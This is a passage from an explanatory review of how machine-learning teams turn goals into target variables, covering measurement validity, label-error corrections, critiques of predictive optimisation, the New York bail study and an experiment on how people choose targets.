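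The available data could favour one of the two questions as a prediction task. A college knows what aid it offered each past applicant and, within months, whether the applicant enrolled, so it has a yes-or-no label for every case. Cook's alternative requires waiting at least five years, and diversity is a property of a whole class, so no single applicant has a label for it. A college can still pursue Cook's goal, but it would need more time and a less standard method. If it wants a working model by next autumn, its records make the enrolment question much easier to ask. That doesn't excuse the college, which also had a clear financial motive.

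### Did the goal change or only become clearer?

A sceptic can reply that CarCorp's goal didn't change, because "lead quality" had no fixed meaning to begin with. According to *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), a guide to data analysis, the first version of a problem is often too vague to answer, and if the data fall short the team should either collect more or adjust the question. CarCorp's data scientists recommended collecting more data and, when that didn't happen, adjusted the question.

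Passi and Barocas accept much of this. They answer that improving lead quality remained recognisable as the aim throughout but changed in practice, because each target implied a different idea of what a good lead was and what would improve it. They don't claim that the goal became a completely different one, and they don't think a perfectly faithful translation was available.

The sceptic is right that the early moves clarified the goal. When people who disagreed about salaries and car stocks settled on financing, they gave a vague word a meaning. The move to the threshold is harder to describe as a clarification. By then the teams had agreed that a good lead for a dealer was one the dealer would finance. A person with a score of 480 whom a dealer would finance was a good lead by that definition, but the threshold made the same person a bad one. A clarification would not have reversed a result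 that already followed from the agreed definition.

CarCorp may have wanted the same thing all along and changed only the proxy. The data scientists kept asking for dealers' decisions, which suggests that they saw the credit score as second best. The halt also counts against the strongest version of the claim. If a goal could be changed to fit any data, the team could have kept going until it found something easy to predict. It stopped because it could find no target that was both predictable and close enough to what CarCorp wanted. But if CarCorp had put the system to use, it would have acted on the proxy, and the company's hope for something better would not have helped a borrower with a score of 480.

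It is harder to say how often this happens. The published case is a single halted project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of problem formulation was especially visible in it. They say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same company. Passi and Jackson describe one of these in detail, from another subsidiary of the same parent company. The subsidiary sold online customer management services and wanted to know which clients were about to cancel. Only 20% to 30% of the clients that the models flagged actually cancelled, so the team replaced the labels "likely" and "not likely" with a list ranked by probability, which the director of data science said would "deemphasize the 30%".

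The two sides in that project also wanted different things from the model. The subsidiary's technology chief cared most about identifying every client who might leave. His staff already contacted 2,700 clients a month, and he would have been delighted to know that these included all 500 who might leave. The data scientists tuned their models to avoid bothering clients who were content. These aims usually conflict, because a model that flags fewer people raises fewer false alarms but misses more of those who leave. The target variable stayed the same throughout, but the two sides judged success differently. The subsidiary's analysts still agreed to test the results. Passi and Sengers (2020), in *Making data science systems work*, likewise describe people in a corporate project negotiating what a system should do and how to judge whether it worked.

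Evidence from other workplaces is more limited but consistent with this. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed in schools and healthcare also changed targets when data or predictions fell short, and the researchers class CarCorp's change as an example of swapping. They cite an earlier study by Kross and Guo, who interviewed ten professionals and found that they went back and forth between framing a problem and analysing the data. But Muller and colleagues, whom they also cite, interviewed fifteen data scientists about how their teams label data and found that some teams wrote their definitions first and then followed them. None of these studies counts how often revising a target moves it away from the goal, or compares that with how often revision brings it closer.

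The word "silent" only partly fits the car-finance story. The analysts proposed the threshold openly, and everyone involved knew that the model now predicted credit scores. But Passi and Barocas heard no explicit debate about the ethical consequences, such as what would happen to people with scores below 500. The team revisited its target repeatedly, but for reasons of cost, data and accuracy. In a 2017 white paper, Barocas and other researchers had warned that teams make many such decisions early and quickly, before they know whether the system will work, and rarely reexamine them critically.

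In the slides for a talk, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas described turning a goal into a formal problem as an opportunity to debate what the problem is, because a formal definition can expose beliefs and values that people had left unspoken. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, lists the choice of target among the main decisions in formulating a problem, and suggests checking whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes related to it. CarCorp could have tried this with the few dealers that shared their decisions. If those dealers had regularly financed people with scores below 500, the team would have had some idea of how many good leads the threshold would discard.

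## The view that the gap is a measurement problem that can be reduced

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that machine learning teams should check their target variables as measurements, as social scientists routinely do with exam marks, questionnaires and income figures. CarCorp could have done this by comparing its credit score threshold with the decisions of a few real dealers. On this view, the difference between Y and Y* is a measurement error that people can estimate and often reduce.

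The basic tool is a measurement model, which relates an unobservable quantity to recorded ones. Height is a simple example, although people can measure it directly. If a person's true height is h, each reading is h + e, where e is the error in that reading. When the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches h. But some errors don't cancel out. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging thousands of those profiles would still overstate people's heights and exaggerate the difference between men and women.

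With a construct, error can also enter through the choice of what to record. A researcher who uses income to measure socioeconomic status assumes both that income tracks status and that the income figures are right. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system miscalculated some people's monthly income because it added up their wages over a one-month window starting when they made a claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get less benefit. A better counting rule would correct the income figure, but a wealthy artist with a small income would still seem to have low status.

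### How to judge a target as an instrument

Some faults in a measure can be detected without knowing Y*. Many American school districts use "value-added" models, which estimate how effective a teacher is from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure lacks reliability, meaning that it gives different readings of the same thing. A reliable measure can still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

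Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, four of which bear most directly on the choice of a target.

Content validity is the extent to which the target covers all of the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

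Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents thought highly of her. The disagreement gives the district a reason to investigate, though it doesn't settle who was right. Agreement can also mislead, because two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to match however badly arrests measure crime.

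A measure lacks discriminant validity when it captures another construct along with the intended one. Medical costs, for instance, depend on both how ill a patient is and how easily the patient can get care, so a model that predicts costs partly predicts access to care.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measure. Value-added scores led some schools to manipulate their results and encouraged teachers to teach to the test, which makes test scores a poorer guide to teaching. This is broader than the ordinary idea of measurement, in which misusing a ruler doesn't make it inaccurate. Jacobs and Wallach include consequential validity because a measure used to decide budgets and jobs also changes what people consider good teaching.

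Jacobs and Wallach themselves note limits to the approach. If two doctors disagree about whether hospital visits track medical need, their dispute is about measurement, and evidence could settle it. Better measurement will not help if they disagree about whether loneliness counts as a medical need, because that is a question of values. Even so, the vocabulary has spread among practitioners. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for finding unfairness in models, now describes choosing a target variable as a measurement decision.

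### What missing records do to a risk score

Once a team can describe an error precisely, it can work out what the error does to a model. In the simplest case, a clinic records a patient's true need with probability r and never records a need that isn't there. A model that learns the records perfectly will then give each patient

recorded risk = r × true risk.

Suppose 40% of the patients in each of two groups need treatment. The clinic records this need for 90% of the patients who have it in group A, whose members visit often, and for 60% in group B. The model scores the average patient in group A at 0.9 × 40% = 36% and the average patient in group B at 0.6 × 40% = 24%. If the clinic offers treatment to anyone above 30%, the average patient in group A qualifies and the average patient in group B does not, although their needs are equal. A patient in group B with a true risk of 60% gets the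 same score as a patient in group A with a true risk of 40%.

Testing on held-out cases would not reveal the problem, and a larger dataset would only make the 24% estimate more precise. Ranking patients within each group still works, because r lowers every score in a group by the same proportion.

If the clinic knows r, the share of needs it records in each group, it can correct each group's recorded rate by dividing it by r. Both 36% divided by 0.9 and 24% divided by 0.6 give 40%. If the clinic wrongly believes that it records 80% of the needs in group B, it will get 30% for that group. The formula also assumes that r is the same for everyone in a group, which would be false if the clinic missed mild cases more often than severe ones.

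Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use a more general version that allows for false records. If α is the chance of recording a need that doesn't exist and β is the chance of missing one that does, then

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk).

Setting α to zero and writing r for 1 − β gives the simpler formula.

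### An accurate model of the wrong outcome

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that even perfect records may describe the wrong thing. A doctor deciding on treatment wants to know how a patient would fare under a particular choice, such as going home without treatment, but the records show how past patients fared under the treatment they actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

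His main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was helping to build models to advise hospitals on which pneumonia patients to admit. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the likely reason was that they gave asthma patients more care, often sending them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on such a model for admissions might have sent these patients home.

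This can happen even when every record is correct. Suppose a hospital sends all asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where 5% die, but 20% would die if sent home. Other pneumonia patients receive ordinary care, and 8% of them die. An accurate model will put the risk at 5% for asthma patients and 8% for everyone else. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthma patient needs to know the 20% risk, which can't be learned from past cases because the hospital never sent such a patient home.

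Tal concludes that better labels cannot remove this bias. Adding more patients from the same hospital would not remove it either, because the hospital would still treat asthma patients the same way. He thinks the doctors and designers should first agree on what to hold equal, such as the quality of care, and then investigate how actual practice departs from it. Readable models and causal methods can help, but someone who knows the field has to decide which comparison makes sense. For example, it would be pointless to estimate how children with asthma would fare if hospitals diagnosed them as adults.

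He takes the idea from the physicists who run atomic clocks. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. The physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in a clock and work out what its frequency would be at zero density. A hospital cannot withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die, so its estimate has to rely more on assumptions.

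### Corrections and their assumptions

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues' method accounts for faulty labels and treatment effects together, because treatment can change a patient's records as well as the patient's health. For example, among patients who were not in need, 64% of those enrolled in one care programme were wrongly labelled as in need because their medical costs were high, compared with 37% of those not enrolled.

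Their method changes the penalty for a wrong prediction during training. Let L₁ be the penalty if the patient truly has the need, L₀ the penalty if not, and r the probability that a patient in need has a record of it. If no records are false, the method assigns a penalty of L₀ to each patient without a record and (L₁ − (1 − r)L₀) ÷ r to each patient with one. The average penalty for patients in need is then L₁ − (1 − r)L₀ + (1 − r)L₀, which equals L₁. The model's average penalty is therefore the same as if it had trained on the true outcomes. The method also reweights past patients so that those who received a given treatment resemble the whole population.

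The weighting assumes that doctors chose treatments using only facts in the data, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. The invented hospital violates the second assumption because it sends every asthma patient to intensive care.

The team also has to know α and β. Guerdan, Coston and their colleagues get them from "anchors", which are points where the true risk is known. If a definitive test has cleared some patients, any needs on their records are false, which gives α. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis can be used to find β in the same way. A separate study of how common the condition is can replace either kind of anchor. If a survey finds that 40% of group B are in need and the clinic's records show 24%, and there are no false records, then r must be 60%.

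They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes and could vary the errors. A model trained on the true outcomes was about 77% accurate. Their correction reached 73% to 75% when they gave it the real error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it had to estimate them, even though the anchors held exactly. A model that allowed for treatment but ignored label errors ranged from 51% to 75%, and in two of the five settings it beat the correction with estimated rates. It did best when false records and missed needs were equally common, at 20% each. Equal error rates pull every risk towards 50% without moving any across it, so they can leave yes-or-no predictions unchanged. In such cases, a correction can make the predictions worse.

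Sometimes a team can pay to observe the true outcome in a small sample and use the results to correct its proxy measure. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses for this purpose. For example, a platform might want to know what share of its posts are scams, and have a classifier that flags 5.4% of all posts. Reviewers check a random sample in which the classifier flags 5% of posts, and they find that 3% are scams. The classifier overstates the share in the sample by two percentage points, and subtracting those from 5.4% gives a corrected estimate of 3.4% for the whole platform.

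This works only if the sample resembles the rest of the posts. If the reviewers mostly see posts that users have reported, they will learn how the classifier performs on reported posts. The team can reweight the sample if it knows how posts reached the reviewers, but Darmon and colleagues advise collecting new labels or narrowing the claim when the mismatch is severe. The relationship between proxy and outcome also has to stay the same in new places and periods. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind in AI research, where people estimate a model's score on a long test from a small part of it. These estimates fail for the best-performing models, which are often the most important.

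Subtracting two points also corrects only the total. It doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks posts, so it doesn't help a team that wants to remove individual scams. Darmon and colleagues say that poor ranking requires a new proxy or a retrained model. They also prove that one standard correction increases the error when the proxy was already adequate, so they recommend diagnosing the fault first. In two of the six applications they list at Meta, the teams rejected every candidate proxy.

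When nobody can observe the construct directly, researchers can combine several imperfect measures of it. Kraus and Kern, in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, build targets with structural equation models, which infer a hidden quantity from what several recorded measures have in common. This approach assumes that what the measures share is the construct. If every measure understates the needs of group B, the combined target will too.

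Validity protocols rely less on formulas. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for researchers who measure social qualities in text. These researchers often convert each document into a list of numbers (an embedding) and treat the distance between two lists as a measure of novelty or creativity. But a large distance may only mean that the documents use different jargon. Under the protocol, researchers first define the quality they want to measure, list what might contaminate the measurement, such as topic and length, and pick documents that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design a measure that suppresses the contamination. For instance, they might have a language model rewrite a paper without its claims to novelty, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. Finally, they publish the results of reliability and validity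 tests on a "Validity Card". The protocol depends on experts agreeing about the examples and, in this example, on the rewriting removing only the novelty.

### Do practitioners avoid the question of validity?

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argues that practitioners often avoid such questions by describing a measurement as a prediction. An economist who wants to know how poor a district is has a measurement problem, because the poverty already exists and the economist has to find out how much there is. Machine learning researchers who estimate it from satellite images or phone records call their work "poverty prediction", and their models predict the value of a particular poverty index. They report how closely the model matches the index and leave others to ask whether the index measures poverty well. In one of Mussgnug's examples, from Rwanda, the index came from a phone survey that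 asked about things like bicycles, refrigerators and the number of children in the household.

Mussgnug would rather treat the trained model as an instrument. People set a watch by a reference clock but use it to tell the time, not to predict what the reference clock would show. Researchers could likewise train a model on survey data and judge it as a measure of poverty. The difference matters when the model and the survey disagree. If the survey's questions suit a region badly, a model that uses satellite images may come closer to the truth there, but its answer would count as an error in its accuracy score. *AI Operationalism* argues that equating poverty with a metric is more than naivety or negligence.

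The interviews that Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues conducted in schools and healthcare support part of this charge. Some participants did use predictive models to measure something that already existed, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing, and the firm cut-offs for predictive performance also fit. But participants also examined validity, usually without the technical terms. One data scientist wanted to detect pupils who were "gaming" a lesson by using hints to finish questions without engaging with them. Wrong answers alone could not identify these pupils, since someone might try hard, use a hint and still answer incorrectly. The data scientist therefore combined accuracy, response time and use of hints, which amounted to a check on content validity.

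The abandoned project on coeliac disease is stronger evidence against Mussgnug. The model predicted test results accurately, so it succeeded by the standard he attributes to practitioners. The data scientist dropped the project after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everybody. But all the participants had graduate training or at least a year's work in their field, and teams without that background may be less likely to notice such a flaw.

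### Corrections need knowledge of Y*

The main objection to the measurement view is that its corrections require the missing information. To divide by r, the clinic has to know what share of true needs it recorded, and calculating that share requires knowing who was truly in need.

After testing their method on simulated data, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues tried it on data from trials of health insurance in Oregon and of job training. They deliberately corrupted some of the labels and tried to recover the average effect of the treatment. The method worked well when they combined the true overall rate with the assumption that some people were at no risk, but it did badly whenever they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. That assumption was false in the Oregon data, where the highest estimated risk was only about 85%. They could discover this because they still had the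 uncorrupted outcomes, and they acknowledge that a team that cannot observe the true outcome cannot run the same check.

Li and colleagues state the objection mathematically. Suppose each document reflects its novelty, c, and its topic, z, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The mixtures (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model that explains the documents by these mixtures fits exactly as well as one that explains them by novelty and topic. Nobody can tell from the documents alone which quantity is novelty. Human judgements about particular documents could identify it, which is why the protocol asks for agreed examples.

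Defenders can reply that two error rates, or a few hundred checked cases, may be enough in place of a full column of Y*. The reply is convincing when the construct is a fact that people can establish with some effort, such as whether a post is a scam or a patient has a disease. It is weaker for medical need or for being a good employee, because an expert's verdict on those is another proxy with its own errors.

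A clinic that can't establish r can at least try a range of values. If it records between 50% and 80% of the needs in group B, the recorded rate of 24% implies a true rate between 30% and 48%. With group A at 40%, the clinic would not know which group needed more care.

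## The view that some goals should not be turned into predictions

A clinic that can't find out which of two groups needs more care could decide not to rank its patients with a model. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) defend a general version of that response in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They argue that a class of systems has faults that redesign cannot easily remove, and that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to justify it first.

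Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimisation for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome and make decisions about individuals based on the prediction. A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions meets all three conditions. A college that admits everyone above a fixed test score doesn't, because it uses no machine learning. A model that imitates past admissions officers doesn't predict a future event, and a ranking of whole high schools isn't a decision about an individual. Part of the attraction of predictive optimisation is that officials need only choose an outcome, and the admission rule is then whatever predicts it best. Wang and colleagues write that this "seems to remove politics from policymaking".

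They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories, conference papers and descriptions of data science contests, and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight for close study because these made serious decisions about many people, were still in use and had enough documentation. Their project website lists the construct and the target for each.

| System | Decision | Construct | Target |
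|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | release before trial, or bail amount | pretrial risk | re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | whether to investigate a family | child maltreatment | foster care or repeated referrals within two years |
| HireVue | whether to hire or interview | job performance | success after joining the firm |
| EAB Navigate | whether to offer a student help | dropping out | varies, e.g. enrolment until next autumn |
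| Upstart | whether to lend, and at what rate | creditworthiness | repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | whether to request a welfare check | suicide risk | an assessment that someone is at high risk |
| Optum ImpactPro | entry to a care programme | medical risk | healthcare costs |
| Velogica | whether to sell life insurance, and at what rate | insurance risk | death or a lapsed policy |

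Wang and colleagues examined each system for seven faults. Two come from problem formulation: the target may not match the construct, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The other five are that the training data come from people or conditions that differ from those in deployment, that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, that error rates differ between groups in ways an algorithm can't repair, that people have no effective way to contest a decision, and that people change their behaviour to suit the measure.

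They found some evidence of all seven faults in every system, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial, meaning that it came from a closely related system or from their own analysis. For Velogica this was true of all seven faults. They plausibly blame secretive developers and a shortage of research, but missing evidence can't count against a system as heavily as a demonstrated fault. They also drew the seven criticisms from past controversies and chose especially consequential systems. The review is good evidence that the faults recur, but it doesn't measure how large they are or how often they occur in less prominent systems.

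### Why an accurate prediction may not help

The Allegheny tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate. Nobody has a record of which children were really mistreated, so the model predicts foster placements and repeated reports. Both depend on what other people do. A neighbour with a grudge can make a second call, and people report Black children more often than other children.

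Jacobs and Wallach emphasise that social scientists also work with imperfect proxies, but Wang and colleagues point out that social scientists usually study groups. If a proxy wrongly counts some children as mistreated and misses as many who were, the county's total may still be about right, but the mistakes don't cancel out for a family that the county investigates without cause.

Some mismatches have nothing to do with measurement. A police force may want to issue more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads.

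Knowing what will happen to someone is different from knowing what would help, even with a perfect target. Suppose a college can offer an adviser to one of two students. The first has an 80% chance of dropping out because she plans to move to another city, and an adviser would reduce it to 78%. The second has a 50% chance because he is failing his courses, and an adviser would reduce it to 30%. If the college ranks students by risk, however accurately, the adviser will go to the first student and reduce her chance of dropping out by 2 percentage points, when the same help would have reduced the second student's by 20.

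A decision can also change the outcome the model predicted. If a lender charges a risky borrower more, the borrower becomes less likely to repay. A team looking for something to predict may also overlook remedies that don't require a prediction. A court with a risk score for every defendant has a reason to jail those with high scores. But some defendants miss hearings because they forget or can't get time off work, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced the number who failed to appear.

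In their view, better data would not fix these problems. A larger set of foster care records would still describe placements, not mistreatment. Past records alone also don't show what would have happened under a different decision, as with the asthma patients. Experiments could show this, but a lender might wait years to see who defaults, and the results might not apply elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues accept that causal methods, simpler models and proper appeals could answer particular criticisms, but argue that each moves a system away from predictive optimisation and loses some of the low cost that made it attractive. Their conclusion is therefore partly a matter of definition, since a system without the faults would no longer clearly count as predictive optimisation. The practical point still holds, because a buyer who was promised a cheap system trained on existing records would not get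 one.

They suggest alternatives to prediction, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or the use of broad categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Age was a predictor of risk, but people could understand the rule and argue about it. Health workers went first partly in recognition of the danger they had accepted, a reason that a model predicting deaths would leave out.

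### From "illegitimate" to failing "on its own terms"

Wang and colleagues changed their central claim between versions of their paper. In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that their concerns made predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they wrote that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", a phrase close to one already in the introduction to the 2023 draft. They also changed how they described their main finding, from a challenge to the systems' legitimacy to a challenge to whether anyone should deploy them.

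The later claim, that a system fails on its own terms, is narrower than the claim that it is illegitimate. It means that the system doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised, rather than that an institution has no right to decide people's fates that way. A developer could avoid this criticism by promising less, for instance that a tool will make fewer mistakes than the current staff.

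The concession is smaller than it looks, however, because the 2023 draft already treated keeping those promises as the minimum condition for legitimacy. In both abstracts, the burden of proof is on developers, and the project website still calls such systems illegitimate by default. But the draft also allowed that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either share its faults or cause other serious harm.

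### The comparison with judges

Defenders of prediction reply that it should be compared with present practice, in which people also rely on poor proxies. Their best evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), a study of bail in New York City.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to return to court. In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision after arrests between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and tested it on held-out cases.

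Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the researchers couldn't score the model on everyone. But which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, and some judges are more lenient than others. The most lenient fifth released 83% of defendants, and the records show what those people did. The researchers could therefore calculate what would have happened if the court had also jailed the released defendants the model ranked riskiest, and compare the result with what stricter judges achieved on similar cases. On average, the stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient judges' rate, and they reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Following the model's ranking would have produced the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

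Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a court in which the model made every decision. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like similar defendants whom judges had released. Under that assumption, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more failures to appear. They also tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The reduction in failures to appear was then 58% of its original size, and the reduction in jailing was 44% of its original size.

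A model can beat judges on its target and still do worse on something else they care about, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call "omitted payoff bias". They checked several such goals and found that releasing defendants by their predicted risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. The share of jailed defendants who were Black, Hispanic or from another minority would have risen from 88.9% under the judges to 90.1% under the model. Requiring the model to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did removed this increase and barely reduced the other gains.

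Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, which judges may also consider, so they used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia as indirect evidence. The experiment gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges had not been meeting their own aims as well as they could before. This is weak evidence, because the judges may simply have deferred to the guidelines.

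The study is a strong reply to doubts about accuracy, but bail in New York suits prediction unusually well. The court records who fails to appear, and a defendant in jail can't flee, so both formulation problems are small. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly for this reason. They said it would be foolish to claim that better predictions of reoffending improve sentencing, because judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse when sentencing. They also compared only jail and release, so their results don't show whether reminders would work better than either.

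The simulated gains depend on judges following the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in their setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. That supports the case against unaided judgement, but also suggests that a real court would lose some of the gains. A research model's success also does not carry over to commercial products. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

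Narayanan, one of the four critics, has since accepted part of the comparison. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he writes that traditional job interviews are not very effective either, so employers may lose little by automating them. He still thinks that having to perform for a machine demeans applicants, a harm that would not show up in any comparison of accuracy.

Much then depends on how many decisions resemble bail. In an earlier paper that Wang and colleagues discuss, Kleinberg and others argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement, which is largely wasted on a patient who dies within a year. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for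 38,533 people who would have lived past the year. The plan could still be worthwhile, because other patients would have the operations instead. But Wang and colleagues object that the model predicts who will die, not who would benefit most from surgery. They say they have found no real problem in which a prediction alone identifies the best intervention.

### Predicting the effect of a decision

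*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include all four critics, responds by proposing that teams formulate the intervention and its effect as well as the outcome. Existing systems have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, although the advisers may have contributed more to the gain than the data did. A dropout warning system in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect.

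Let Y be 1 if a student drops out and 0 if not. Write Y(0) for what would happen to the student without an adviser and Y(1) for what would happen with one. A risk model ranks students by the average of Y(0) among people with the same features X. Liu and colleagues' alternative is to rank them by

expected benefit = average of Y(0) − Y(1) among people with features X.

For the two students this is 80 − 78 = 2 percentage points and 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points, so the second student gets the adviser. Many existing systems estimate neither quantity, because they learn from records that mix people who had help with people who didn't. This mixing causes what Tal calls target specification bias.

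The people at highest risk may not be the ones a service helps most. One American programme scored unemployed workers from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. Black and colleagues, whose study Liu and colleagues discuss, found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

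Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release, in the form of electronic monitoring, for defendants whose risk scores passed a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants. At similar levels of risk, though, it helped white non-Hispanic defendants more on average than Black or white Hispanic defendants. A single threshold could therefore lead the county to monitor people who benefit little from it. Liu and colleagues say these estimates are too preliminary to settle policy.

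They also accept that an institution may have good reasons to rank by risk, such as a belief that the worst-off should come first even if others would benefit more. They ask only that the institution defend this as a moral choice and not assume it is also the efficient one.

Estimating benefit requires much more from the data. The team must know who received the intervention, and must make the same two assumptions about past decisions that Guerdan, Coston and colleagues' correction for treatment requires. If judges tended to supervise defendants who seemed evasive, and nobody recorded that impression, the estimate could be wrong. A randomised trial deals with such hidden influences, but finding out who benefits most is harder than finding out whether a programme works on average. Staff also have to use the results. In one large pilot, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended the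 employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit.

The proposal addresses the criticism that predictions don't identify good decisions, but it does not resolve the mismatch between target and construct. Someone still has to choose Y, and Liu and colleagues say it can be extremely difficult to relate short-term, measurable outcomes to broader goals. They want teams to discuss goals with the people concerned before looking at data, whereas the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed usually started with the data they had.

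A poor choice of Y can even reverse the answer. Suppose 30% of released defendants would commit a new offence without supervision and 24% would with it. If the police catch half of the offenders in both groups, re-arrest rates will be 15% and 12%, which understates the benefit of supervision but preserves its direction. But people under supervision are easier to catch. If the police catch three quarters of supervised offenders and half of unsupervised ones, the re-arrest rates will be 18% with supervision and 15% without. Even a faultless randomised trial with re-arrest as the outcome would then lead researchers to conclude that supervision makes people more likely to offend.

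## Do accuracy scores pull people away from the goal?

Defenders of the craft trust practitioners to keep the goal in mind while they search for a workable target, but Passi and Barocas doubt that they do. Interviews and fieldwork can't settle this because nobody knows what the same people would have chosen with different information. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which 48 people chose targets from the same data using different versions of a program.

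The participants were students who had completed at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 of them had applied it to a real problem. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to offer therapy to students with mental health problems, and in the other, tutoring to students whose academic performance had dropped.

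For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no outcomes from a student survey. The mental health outcomes ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand washing and online grocery shopping. A target could be one outcome or two joined by "or", so there were ten single targets and 45 pairs. The program trained a model for each target a participant tried and reported the model's sensitivity, which is the share of students with a positive label that the model correctly identifies. Guo and colleagues told participants that a target's relevance to the goal and the model's sensitivity both mattered, and let them decide how to balance the two.

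The program came in four versions:

- With no recommendations, participants built targets by hand and saw how well a model predicted each one.
- The relevance-first version ranked all 55 targets by a relevance score, and participants clicked on a target to see its sensitivity.
- The performance-first version ranked the targets by sensitivity and gave no relevance score.
- The trade-off version showed both scores and put at the top the targets for which no alternative was both more relevant and easier to predict.

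Each participant did both tasks, with a different version each time and at most 15 minutes per task, so 24 people used each version.

A text-embedding model turned the descriptions of the target and the goal into vectors, and the relevance score measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. To check the scores, four other students, who had not seen them, judged which of two targets was more relevant for 30 pairs per task. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On mental health, kappa was 0.44 between the students' judgements and the model's scores, and 0.45 among the students. On academic performance, it was 0.64 and 0.49. The scores therefore matched the students' judgements about as well as those judgements matched one another, which was only moderately well.

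### What people chose

Participants who saw no relevance score chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Relevance hidden | Relevance shown | Lead of "hidden" in sensitivity | Lead of "shown" in relevance, by text model | Lead of "shown" in relevance, by participants' judgements |
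|---|---|---|---|---|
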